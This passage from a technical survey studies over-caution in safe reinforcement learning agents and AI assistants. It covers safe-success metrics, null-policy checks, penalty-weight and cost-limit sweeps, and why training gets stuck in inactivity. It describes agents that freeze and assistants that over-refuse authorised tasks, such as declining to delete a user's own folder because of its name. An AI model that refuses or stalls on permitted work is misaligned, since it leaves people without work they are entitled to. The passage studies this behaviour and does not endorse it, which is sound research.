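The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation, the success rate is the share that end in a delivery, and the safe success rate is the share that end in a delivery without any violation:

| Agent | Violation rate | Success rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
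| Reckless | 45% | 95% | 55% |
| Useful | 5% | 85% | 82% |
| Frozen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The useful agent ranks first only on safe success, the rate at which an agent completes the task without a violation. The frozen agent has the lowest violation rate, and the reckless agent has the highest success rate.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, use safe success as the main score for 97 simulated robot-arm tasks. If S_i is 1 when episode i reaches its goal and V_i is 1 when it contains a violation, the safe success rate over N episodes is

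(1/N) Σ S_i(1 − V_i).

A robot can get a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. In one test scene, the robot has to move a coffee can that is propping up a bottle. It commits a violation if it moves the can before making the bottle safe, so a robot that never moves the can commits no violation.

Safe success has a weakness too, because a collision and a harmless time-out lower it equally. An agent with 82 safe deliveries and 18 collisions gets the same score as one with 82 safe deliveries and 18 time-outs, so testers also need to report the violation rate.

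Instructions, like penalties, can leave it unclear whether an agent has become safer or just less active. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, found that warning language-model agents about prohibited actions lowered the share of unsafe episodes for most kinds of risk. To help distinguish safer behavior from inactivity, a separate analysis of 2,688 episodes covered both safety and task utility.

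### Scoring an agent that does nothing

The cheapest check is to run the null policy through the whole evaluation. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this a condition for trusting any headline score. If f is the score, the null agent must do worse than a reference agent by some positive margin ε:

f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent).

The paper applied the rule to agents that move database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One score measured how closely the new code's output matched the old code's. Two empty outputs counted as a perfect match, and the Oracle code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 units. An empty migration beat the real agent on every headline score published until then. The paper also forbids optimising for a score that fails this check, because optimisation could raise the score by making the agent do less.

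In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found a similar fault in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, are impossible by design, and the empty agent passes them because it changes nothing. The effect is much smaller on the retail tasks, where doing nothing passes 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

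When a ticket is non-refundable, the right outcome is to leave it alone, so an agent that does nothing gets credit without checking the fare rules. Testers can keep such tasks if they score them separately from tasks where the requested change is allowed. If the scores are combined, an agent that changes many tickets correctly can score lower than one that never opens a booking.

Running the null policy on a robot also measures the return and cost of waiting, which the previous section called R₀ and C₀. If waiting is unsafe, as it is in a forklift lane, even a frozen robot will commit violations. Comparison with the null policy is weakest at detecting partial over-caution, since a robot that delivers one parcel in ten still does better than one that delivers none.

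### Episodes that end in neither success nor violation

Evaluations can classify each episode as a safe success, a violation or neither. Where waiting is safe, an episode in which the agent freezes always counts as "neither". A study of obstacle avoidance shows that many other failures do too.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals behind two pillars that it could not see. The pillars stayed in nearly the same place, so the arm could learn from experience where they were. At every step, the arm lost reward for each pillar within 8 cm of its tip:

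λ_s · ((8 − distance in cm)/8)².

With λ_s = 1.5, the penalty was 1.5 at the pillar's surface and fell to zero at a distance of 8 cm. Hitting a pillar added a separate penalty of 0.2 per step but did not end the episode. The arm could pass straight through a pillar and still reach the goal, so the success rate alone gave almost no information about safety.

Hao compared arms trained with and without the proximity penalty, using 30 training runs for each and testing every run on 50 goals. These are the results with pillars of the size used in training:

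| Outcome | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| Any collision | 0% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 5.7% | 1.0% |

The penalty removed all the collisions, but time-outs without a collision rose from 1.0% to 5.7%. On collisions alone, the penalty is a clear improvement, while the difference in safe success is small enough to be chance.

The 5.7% of episodes in which the arm neither reached the goal nor hit anything would include any in which it froze short of the pillars. They would also include any in which it kept moving but missed the goal, so the figure is not proof of freezing. Hao did not establish the cause.

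The penalised arm missed most often at the far edge of the goal area, where it reached 84% of goals, compared with 98% elsewhere. Without the penalty, the arm reached 99% in both areas. Longer detours alone are unlikely to explain the misses. The penalised arm's average path was 0.57 m and it could move up to 5 cm per step, so a typical trip needs about a dozen full-sized steps out of the 100 allowed. When it missed, the arm may have stopped early, moved back and forth, or hovered just outside the 3 cm circle that counts as reaching the goal.

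Hao also tested a conventional planner that could see the pillars and avoid them. It never collided and reached 90% of the goals. With avoidance switched off, it collided in every episode and still reached only 90%, so caution had not caused its misses. Removing the penalty from the learned arm raised the share of goals it reached, which suggests that the penalty had contributed to its misses. The outcomes alone don't show whether the far goals were no longer worth the penalty for approaching them or the penalty made reaching them harder to learn.

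The penalty also made the arm's path 19% longer. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 cm to 5.5 cm without retraining, the safe success rate was 89.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without it. The extra clearance was therefore useful if the designer expected that the arm might meet larger pillars than in training, but otherwise it brought little benefit and was over-cautious.

### Logging what the agent did

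A tester needs a record of each episode to interpret the "neither" group. A motionless robot travels almost no distance. An oscillating robot may travel a long way but keeps returning to the same few positions, which the tester can detect by dividing the floor into cells and counting repeat visits. A slow robot is still getting closer to the goal when time runs out, and would finish with a longer time limit. If all 13 of the useful agent's unfinished deliveries were of this kind, that agent would be slow rather than freezing.

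Training logs can show when freezing began. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) keeps running counts of all episodes that reach the goal and of those that reach it without violating any constraint. If both counts stop rising and violations disappear, the agent has probably stopped attempting the task. If only the safe count stops rising, the agent is still reaching goals but violating constraints on the way. The paper also finds these counts easier to compare across environments than average rewards, which change when the safe path gets longer.

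Some apparent failures are scoring errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 failures and found 16 in which the automatic checker had rejected legitimate work, often because the agent had solved the task in a way the checker did not allow for. The paper recommends deciding whether the fault lies in the task, the recorded evidence, the checker or the agent before explaining the agent's behaviour.

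Testers can't tell from a log alone whether a robot stood still out of caution or because it couldn't do the task. To tell the two apart, they need a comparison like Hao's, in which they remove the safety term and check whether the failures remain.

### Return and cost at several limits

When a task has a graded reward, success and failure are too coarse a measure, so testers report total reward and total hazard penalty instead. A low reward is hard to interpret from a single test, because it may be the best available under a strict limit on the penalty. Repeating the test at several limits shows whether the agent earns more reward when the limit is looser.

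If a tester trains the delivery robot from the opening example separately for limits of 0, 1 and 4, its return should rise from 7 to 9 to 10. A robot that earns 7 at all three limits is appropriately careful at a limit of 0 and over-cautious at the other two. A robot that earns 0 at all three is probably stuck or incapable, since even the strictest limit allows a useful route. On real tasks nobody knows the best possible returns in advance, so testers estimate them from the best agents they can train. If all of those agents are over-cautious, the estimates will be too low and testers will miss some of the over-caution.

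The choice of cost measure also matters, because averaging over steps can make an inactive agent look safer. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) lists the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, among the standard measures. Suppose a robot touches water twice during a 20-step crossing, for a rate of 0.1. A second robot touches water twice in its first 20 steps, then stands still for 80 more. Its rate is only 0.02, although it had just as many violations and did not complete the crossing.

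Eckel and colleagues propose a different measure, the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps divided by the length of the episode. Unlike the standard measures, it distinguishes one long violation from several brief ones with a similar total cost. But idle time can lower this score too, so it needs to be paired with a measure of task performance.

### Averages that hide frozen runs

Training the same agent several times with different random seeds can produce some policies that work and some that never reach the goal. When Hao doubled λ_s to 3, safe success averaged 55.6% over ten runs. Three of those runs reached at most 8% of goals, so the other seven must have averaged between 76% and 79%. A designer who saw only the overall average might think the arm fails almost half the time and try to improve its steering, when the larger problem is that some runs never learned the task.

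The average across runs can also look acceptable when a single deployed run might perform far worse. With another learning algorithm, SAC, the penalised arm had an average safe success of 85.5% over 20 runs. Two of those runs reached fewer than half of their goals, while the other 18 averaged 94.6%.

An average over all runs can conceal a few in which the agent froze. Testers can avoid this by reporting every run, or at least the worst ones. Safety researchers already do something similar for cost with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the 5% of episodes with the highest cost. The same calculation applied to return would reveal the frozen runs.

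### When a refusal is an error

A count of an assistant's refusals includes both justified refusals and over-refusals, so the tester has to check whether the assistant could have proceeded safely in each case.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) defines over-refusal in terms of the next actions, at each step, that break no rule and still leave a way to complete the task. An agent over-refuses an authorised task if it fails the task and, at a step where at least one such action was available, refused, stopped, gave an unusable reply or avoided a safe action that the task required. A failure through lack of skill does not count unless the record shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted. The over-refusal rate is the share of authorised tasks that the agent over-refuses.

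Suppose an assistant has to delete a folder called "customer passwords", and a file inside explains that the passwords are fake and that the user owns the folder. If the assistant refuses because of the folder's name, it has over-refused, since it could safely have read the file first. If it reads the file but mistypes the delete command, it has made an ordinary mistake. Stopping would be correct if the passwords were real and the user had no authority to delete them.

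This measure depends on knowing that a safe path existed. Luo and colleagues design each of their tasks to have at least one safe solution, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that a task can be completed. Without such a check, a sensible agent can look overcautious because its task was impossible. Even when a safe path exists, the tester must confirm that the agent could have found it with the information it had.

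The main scores in *AgentBoundary*, which are simpler than its definition of over-refusal, record how often agents complete authorised tasks that look risky and how often they avoid harm in forbidden tasks that look routine. A low completion score can therefore result from lack of skill as well as caution. The small model SmolLM3-3B completed 4.6% of the authorised tasks that look risky, but it handled only 2.6% of all tasks properly, so lack of skill explains its result better than excess caution does.

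### Matched tasks

A stronger way to separate skill from caution is to give the agent two versions of a task that need the same skills but differ in danger. Yang and colleagues write four versions of each task, keeping the tools and the general workflow the same while changing how risky the request looks and whether it is permitted:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Easy benign | Covert malicious |
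| Looks risky | Hard benign | Openly harmful |

An agent should complete the two permitted versions and decline the two forbidden ones. An agent that refuses everything gets two of the four right, as does one that does everything it is told. An agent that judges only by appearances also gets two right, because it completes the easy benign and covert malicious versions and refuses the rest. All three score 50% overall, so evaluators need the results for each version to distinguish them.

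The most direct test for over-caution compares how an agent handles two permitted versions of a task that differ only in the alarming language added to the second. If the agent completes the first version but refuses the second, it can use the tools, and the wording probably caused the refusal. An agent that fails both may lack the skill.

The comparison is less informative when the harmless tasks are too easy. An assistant that answers questions about recipes and refuses every request containing the word "password" would score perfectly on a test set whose harmless half consisted of recipes. The hard benign version fixes this by keeping the easy version's safe steps and adding only misleading signs of danger. The hazard-free rooms that researchers use to check a robot's basic skill have the same weakness. A better comparison would keep the obstacles but make them harmless, for instance by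 replacing the wet patches with dry mats that the robot can recognise as safe.

Comparing matched tasks also works only if the agent can tell the two versions apart. Hao's arm could not see the pillars, so its path depended only on the goal. It would miss the same goals if the pillars were removed after training. A tester who relied on that comparison would conclude that the arm lacked skill, even though arms trained without the penalty reached 99% of the goals. When an agent has learned its caution as a fixed habit, the useful comparison is between agents trained with and without the penalty.

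## Experiments that vary the penalty weight or the cost limit

Hao's comparison used only a few settings of one penalty. A sweep tests many weights or several cost limits and keeps everything else the same. With enough training runs at each setting, a consistent difference in return must come from the weight or the limit. It is harder to establish why the return fell, because an agent that has frozen can get the same score as one that never learned the task.

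### One limit for every task

In the original Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode in all 18 environments with hazards. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), compares the adjustable penalty weight to a fine for collisions that the algorithm raises until a self-driving car's collision rate is acceptable.

All the environments had the same cost limit, but some had more hazards than others. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, kept 35% of the unconstrained return in the nine environments with fewer hazards and 13% in the nine with more. Adding hazards under a fixed limit has much the same effect as tightening the limit, because the agent has more chances of a violation in each metre it travels.

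The robot's body made an even larger difference. The two simpler robots kept 35% and 37% of their unconstrained return, while a four-legged robot called Doggo kept none. Doggo had learned to walk when Ray and colleagues trained it without the safety term, so the safety term was responsible for the loss. They concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. The scores would be the same whether Doggo learned to walk and then stopped or never learned because of an early penalty. The evidence is also thin because Ray and colleagues used only three seeds per environment, and they warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show each algorithm at its best.

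### Twenty-five fixed weights

Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite modelled on Safety Gym. In four of them, a simple robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant move forward as fast as they can under a speed limit.

For each task, they trained agents at 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each weight had ten seeds and each run lasted 35 million steps, for a total of 2,000 runs. They used another 480 runs to compare three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task.

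The weight in these experiments is not quite the λ of J_R − λJ_C. Let g_R be the change to the policy that raises return fastest, and g_C the change that raises cost fastest. Each update moves the policy in the direction

(1 − u)g_R − uβg_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = |g_R|/|g_C|.

The factor β makes the two changes equally large, so at λ = 1 reward and cost have equal influence on the update, whatever units the designer used. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced this scaling in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. When they multiplied the rewards of a goal task by 10 or by 0.1, learning hardly changed. The scaling solves the problem that halving all rewards halves the R/C threshold. However, λ = 2 no longer subtracts two reward points per unit of cost, so these weights can't be compared directly with that threshold.

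As λ rose, both return and cost fell on nearly every task, but return rose slightly over short stretches on the box-pushing and Hopper tasks. Spoor and colleagues think these rises may come from smoothing over seeds whose results varied widely.

How fast return fell as the penalty weight rose depended on the task. Spoor and colleagues used the sweep to pick the weights that should give costs of 25 and 10. On the goal task these were 2.31 and 4.67, and the higher weight cut the return from 23.80 to 5.80. On the circle task they were 0.80 and 1.07, and the return fell only from 45.16 to 43.42.

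A weight that works well for one task can work poorly for another, even with the same robot and cost limit. Reaching a cost of 25 took a weight of 0.73 on the box-pushing task and 4.33 on the button task. A designer who reused 4.33 on the goal task would be close to the weight of 4.67 that left a return of only 5.80 there.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same dependence on the task. The paper caps the penalty weight λ at the largest tested value up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns with no penalty. In a goal task with a car-like robot, none of the eight tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 met this threshold, so the paper set the cap at 0.3, which came closest.

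### The price of a tighter limit

Spoor and colleagues measure how restrictive a cost limit is by the slope of the return-cost frontier at that limit, dR/dC. The slope is the extra return an agent could earn per additional unit of cost allowed, or equivalently, the return it gives up per unit of cost avoided.

The return lost per unit of cost reduction varies across the runs in which the algorithm adjusted λ to meet a limit. The table gives averages over ten seeds for the gradient rule, the ordinary Lagrangian adjustment of λ. Its last column divides the drop in return by the drop in measured cost.

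| Task | Return at a limit of 25 | Return at a limit of 10 | Share of return lost | Return lost per unit of cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 41.80 | 42.43 | None | None |
| Goal | 22.83 | 6.62 | 71% | 0.98 |
| Button | 5.59 | 0.47 | 92% | 0.27 |
| Push | 4.38 | 0.59 | 87% | 0.23 |

Avoiding a unit of cost reduced return most on the goal task, but the button and push tasks lost a larger share of their return because their returns were small to begin with. The slope, or return lost per unit of cost avoided, is therefore hard to compare across tasks with different reward scales. Spoor and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes on the speed-limited tasks to reward scale, since returns on those tasks are in the thousands.

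The return lost per unit of cost reduction also varies along a single frontier. For Hopper, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues describe the circle task's frontier as steep below a cost of about 20. But their own agents lost little return in that range, earning 42.43 at a cost of 9.61 and 43.42 at a cost of 3.91, so the steep part probably begins at a lower cost.

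Such a drop counts as over-caution if the designer could accept a cost of 25 and chose 10 only as a safety margin. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should set a stricter limit for this purpose, because individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average stays within it. That margin would reduce the return by 71% on the goal task but would not reduce it on the circle task.

On the goal task with a limit of 10, the average cost was 9.06 and the standard deviation across seeds was only 2.46, so all ten robots were still incurring costs. The hazards in that task don't move, so the robots were almost certainly still driving around and reaching few goals rather than freezing.

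The button task result is harder to interpret because the return of 0.47 is about what a motionless robot would get, but the average cost was 7.78. In Safety Gym's version of the task, moving obstacles can run into a motionless robot, so it could still incur costs. Running the null policy would show how much of the 7.78 comes from staying still.

On the Ant task, a fixed penalty weight meant to give a cost of 25 instead gave a cost of 0.52 and a return of −2,602, while both adaptive rules had returns above 3,300. The poor return is hard to explain by freezing, even though the cost was very low, because an ant that stood still should not lose thousands of points on a task that rewards forward speed. A few runs that failed badly probably lowered the average, since the standard deviation across seeds was 6,697.

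### Adjusting the weight during training

The gradient rule updates λ after each batch of experience:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is a step size, and the maximum keeps λ from going below zero. λ rises by 10η when cost exceeds the limit by 10 and falls by the same amount when cost is 10 below it.

This rule reacts to the excess built up over all past updates. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 1 and its cost falls from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1. λ keeps rising as the cost falls, and peaks when the cost reaches 1. The robot keeps getting more careful than the limit requires until λ has come down again. It then becomes careless, and the cycle can repeat. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this kind of update can lag further behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

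Stooke and colleagues recognised the gradient rule as one part of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or speed at a target. Their rule uses all three parts:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D).

- The proportional term, K_P(J_C − d), responds to the current excess. It raises λ as soon as cost goes over the limit and weakens as cost comes back down, which damps the cycle.
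- The integral term uses I, the running total of past excesses, which cannot go below zero. It keeps up the pressure until a lasting violation is gone. With K_P and K_D at zero, it gives the ordinary gradient rule.
- The derivative term uses D, the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. It can raise λ before the agent reaches the limit.

In a task where Doggo presses buttons, adding the proportional term damped the swings in cost while keeping return high. Speeding up the integral term alone, by raising K_I from 0.001 to 0.1, also removed the swings but lowered return. At the higher setting, the penalty weight λ jumped between values that made the agent almost ignore cost and values that made it almost ignore reward. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower return to these jumps, since a steadier λ let the agent keep learning the task at every update. An agent can therefore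 lose competence because λ changes too sharply, even if its average value is reasonable.

Their best results also improved on those of Ray and colleagues in Safety Gym, so meeting the limits did not require losing as much return as agents lost in 2019.

Spoor and colleagues compared the gradient rule, a PID rule and a fixed weight chosen from their sweep on 16 combinations of task and limit. None was consistently best. Among methods whose average cost stayed within the limit, the gradient rule had the highest return in seven combinations, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining combination, the goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, with costs of 25.48 for the fixed weight, 25.52 for the gradient rule and 30.84 for PID.

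PID and the fixed weight each had an average cost above the limit in seven combinations, and the gradient rule did in four. Some of these overshoots were tiny, but on the goal task with a limit of 10, PID had a cost of 27.47. Because PID had almost three times the permitted cost, its return of 22.34 can't be fairly compared with the gradient rule's 6.62.

The PID result is weak evidence about the controller Stooke and colleagues proposed. Spoor and colleagues tested one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains between 0.1 and 1, at least a thousand times larger. With such small gains, λ may not have had time to rise enough. Training had 1,750 batches of 20,000 steps. If λ changed once per batch, a steady excess of 17 would add only about 3 to it over the run, and the goal task needed a weight of about 4.67 to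 reach a cost of 10. The gradient rule's step size was 350 times the PID rule's integral gain, so the two rules differed in speed of response as well as in form.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, compared seven safe-learning methods, including both adaptive rules, on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each method was tuned, and the overall conclusion was similar, with no method performing best on every task.

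Results also varied widely between seeds. On the circle task with a limit of 25, the gradient rule's average return was 41.80, with a standard deviation of 10.25, while PID's was 46.10, with a standard deviation of 0.96. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed weight's average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Tomilin and colleagues checked how many seeds a reliable comparison needs and found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. By that measure, the three seeds used in the 2019 experiments were too few.

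Because the best method changed with the limit, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at several limits, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 15 and 40 for the goal task, 50 and 150 for the button task, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. Their button-task runs used limits of 10 and 25, both below the limits they recommend, which may be why no method had a return above 6.

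### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow, oscillate or die. An agent has to create patterns, remove them or reach an exit, and it can damage other patterns on the way. The penalty counts these side effects, not contact with hazards. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports sweeps on all three tasks.

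On the pattern-removal task, small penalties made little difference to performance or side effects. Once the penalty weight λ passed about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell close to zero as the agent gave up reward to avoid them. No intermediate weight gave a good compromise, because side effects fell only after performance had already dropped.

This resembles the jump from the fast route to standing still in the earlier three-route example, but that example doesn't explain the range of weights where performance fell before side effects did. Suppose a higher weight moved an agent from policy A to policy B, which has a lower return and no lower cost. A would still score higher than B at the new weight, so an agent that found the best policy would never make that change. If the measured side effects match the ones penalised in training, the agents in that range were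 failing to find the best policy for their weight, and a better choice of λ would not fix that.

Pattern creation was harder. The combined score was

75(reward) + 25(1 − length/1000) − 200(side effects),

so an agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores zero. Every trained agent in the sweep scored below zero. Agents could have a moderately high reward or few side effects, but no weight gave both. By this score, they would all have done better to stand still. Weights & Biases notes that a safe agent may have to leave this task half finished, so stopping there need not be over-caution.

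The navigation sweep varied both the discount factor γ and the penalty. In pattern creation, the experimenters had kept γ fairly low, at 0.97, so that agents would still get credit for patterns they later destroyed by accident. They expected a higher γ to help in navigation, where the exit can be far away. Raising γ had only a weak effect on the overall score, and the penalty mattered much more, so this sweep shows little evidence of the freezing that discounting can cause in theory.

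In the navigation tasks, heavier penalties reduced side effects but still left substantial damage. Each level had a region of fragile green patterns and a region of robust yellow ones, where new random growth soon covers any disturbance. Agents did not reliably go through the yellow region and avoid the green one at any penalty weight. Raising λ doesn't teach an agent which patterns are fragile, and an agent that can't tell fragile patterns from robust ones can reduce the damage only by moving less or by luck.

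### Removing one part at a time

The sweeps so far trained agents from scratch, so a poor score could mean that the agent never learned the task. *SafeDojo* (2026) starts from a robot policy that already has some skill. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. *SafeDojo* trains it inside a video predictor, so the arm can practise without real collisions. One network scores task progress, another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle, and the gradient rule adjusts their relative weight.

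The paper removed parts of the method one at a time on a simulated task of picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. The first row below gives the policy's results before this training.

| Version | Completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 10% |
| Full method | 60% | 48% |
| Fixed weight instead of an adaptive one | 68% | 46% |
| No reward for task progress | 3% | 3% |

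Without the task-progress reward, the arm was trained only on the safety cost, as if λ were infinitely large. Completion fell to 3%, from the 20% the policy had started with, so the training destroyed skill the arm already had. Episodes lasted 298 steps on average, compared with 203 for the full method, so the arm rarely finished early. These figures don't show whether it stood still or moved without purpose.

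Replacing the adaptive weight with a fixed one raised completion by eight percentage points but lowered safe success, meaning completion without hitting anything, by two. The share of episodes in which the arm completed the task but hit something rose from 12% to 22%. The adaptive version would therefore look over-cautious if completion were the only measure. The two-point difference in safe success, on a single task, is too small to establish which version is better on that measure.

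The starting penalty weight mattered even though the algorithm adjusted it later. At 0.1, the arm completed the task in 46% of episodes and did so safely in 38%. At 0.2 these figures rose to 74% and 58%, and at 0.6 they fell to 36% and 26%. Too little caution also reduced completion, because collisions could block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target away.

Training used only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the algorithm had little time to correct a poorly chosen starting penalty weight. The version with a starting weight of 0.2 ended with an average predicted cost of 0.101, against a limit of 0.2. At the paper's step size of 0.05, that gap lowers the weight by about 0.005 per update. Lowering the weight from 0.6 to 0.2 at that rate would take about 80 updates, which is most or all of the training.

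The heavier penalty at 0.6 seems to have disrupted learning as well as discouraging risk, so excess caution may not fully explain the poor result. If the heavier weight had only made the arm more careful, the episodes it completed should have been safer. Instead, 28% of them involved a collision, compared with 22% at a starting weight of 0.2.

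## Experiments on why training stays stuck in inactivity

A heavy penalty can disrupt learning, as it seems to have done to the SafeDojo arm. But an agent can also freeze under a reasonable weight or limit. In that case, a useful policy exists and scores higher than standing still, but training never reaches it.

Lowering the hazard penalty weight λ is the obvious fix for an agent whose objective favours inactivity, but it may do little for one whose training got stuck there. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to find a policy that scores better than the inactive one on the same objective. Explaining why training got stuck requires another experiment that changes only the suspected cause.

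### Early penalties

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it may run into many hazards before it first reaches its goal. If the penalties are heavy, it may learn to avoid moving before it has any evidence that moving can earn a reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) tests for this effect in Island Navigation, a small grid world where an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal. Stepping into the water brings a heavy penalty and ends the episode. Nothing else affects the score, so an agent that wanders on dry land until the 100-step cut-off scores zero.

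The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available move. It mostly picked the move with the highest estimate, called a Q-value. Its input was an image of the whole grid. Each episode used one of four maps with different starting points, goals and water, so that the agent could not simply memorise a sequence of moves.

After some early exploration, the agent settled into stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start. It could only move left, right, up or down, so this was the closest it could get to standing still. Its Q-values were low everywhere, even for cells well away from the water.

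Mani and colleagues trained a second DQN that also received the number of steps from its current cell to the nearest water. This agent gave low values to cells one step from the water and high values to cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. Both agents had the same maps, reward and penalty, so the first agent's objective also favoured walking to the goal, but its training got stuck before it learned how.

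The first agent probably generalised too widely. In an image of the whole island, a cell beside the water looks much like a cell two steps inland, so a penalty beside the water can also lower the network's estimate for the inland cell. Once the agent stops visiting the inland cells, it no longer collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

This experiment isolates the effect of the extra information, but not the effect of early penalties. To test that, Mani and colleagues would have needed to change when the penalties arrived, for example by starting with small ones and raising them later. A control agent given a different extra number would also have helped, since any hint about position might make the maps easier to tell apart.

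Reinforcement learning agents often give too much weight to their first experiences, a tendency called primacy bias. One known remedy is to reset the agent during training so that it can learn afresh. When Mani and colleagues tried this, the DQN had far more failures and did not perform significantly better. If the lasting influence of early penalties were the only problem, resetting should have helped. The reset agent may have met the same water and learned the same avoidance again, in which case the more basic problem would be that it cannot tell safe cells from risky ones.

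### Learning how far away the danger is

Outside a grid world, an agent rarely knows its exact distance from danger, so Mani and colleagues had their agents learn an estimate. After each episode, the program labels every state the agent visited with the number of actions it took from there to reach an unsafe state. If the agent never reached one, the label is a fixed maximum. A second network learns to predict these labels. For each state it outputs a probability for every range of steps, such as one to four or five to eight, and its loss is

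−log p,

where p is the probability it gave to the range that turned out to be correct. The agent then receives all these probabilities as extra inputs. In Safety Gym, the network looks 80 steps ahead in ranges of four, which adds 20 numbers to what the agent sees.

The labels come from the agent's recent past, including episodes under earlier versions of its policy, so they depend more on the place than on the agent's current habits. A delivery robot beside a wet patch would get a high probability for the lowest range even if it had recently stopped going near the water.

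Mani and colleagues added the estimate to four existing algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to satisfy the cost limit at every update instead of adjusting a multiplier. They tested these on a simulated hand that turns a pen to a target angle, a driving simulator, and two Safety Gym tasks. The table shows results for CPO, averaged over five seeds. Costs are those accumulated during training.

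| Task | Performance: CPO | Performance: CPO with the estimate | Cost: CPO | Cost: CPO with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and pen (return; failures) | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving (success rate; total cost) | 9% | 47% | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Goal (return; cost per 1,000 steps) | 6.25 | 11.63 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Button (return; cost per 1,000 steps) | 0.91 | 2.21 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

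The estimate raised performance and lowered cost on every task, though results varied widely between seeds. On the driving task the standard deviation was 34 percentage points.

These results are better evidence that the changes to CPO improved skill than that they cured freezing. If plain CPO had only been too cautious, it should have had a lower cost than the improved version, but its cost was higher on all four tasks. However, the costs cover all of training, so plain CPO may have taken too many risks early on and become too cautious by the end.

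Comparing different estimates gives some support to the idea that the agents lacked information about places. CPO did not improve when Mani and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single number, the current policy's expected chance of reaching an unsafe state. They think this is because CPO already estimates that quantity. Training the step estimate only on the current policy's episodes helped, and including older episodes helped more.

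Switching from distance sensors to colour images on the goal task cut plain CPO's return from 6.45 to 2.54, while the return of the version with the estimate fell proportionally less, from 11.63 to 8.13. This fits the explanation that agents do badly when they can't easily work out which places are dangerous, but images also make every other part of the task harder to learn.

The network's estimate can also miss distant hazards that the agent can no longer avoid. If an agent is at the start of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard, the network rates its position as safe because the hazard is many steps away.

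Mani and colleagues also varied CPO's cost limit on the pen task, where dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode. As they tightened the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but performed worse. At a limit of 0.01, which allows roughly one dropped pen per hundred episodes, the hand learned nothing about the task and did not move. A limit of zero also prevented learning on this task and on three walking and running tasks, so they used 0.1 for their main experiments.

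They say the motionless hand is stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and blame penalties early in training. The sweep changed only the limit, so it can't confirm either claim. Even a hand that turns the pen well may drop it more than once in a hundred attempts, in which case keeping still could be the right response to the limit. A better test would be to train a hand under a looser limit and then tighten the limit. If that hand kept its skill at 0.01, the motionless one must have been stuck.

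### How CPO's recovery phase can trap an agent

Another possible explanation for the motionless hand is CPO's update rule. CPO searches only policies close to the current one (the trust region), because its predictions about more distant policies are unreliable. If any policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO picks the one with the highest return. If none does, CPO enters a recovery phase, in which it picks the policy with the lowest cost and ignores return.

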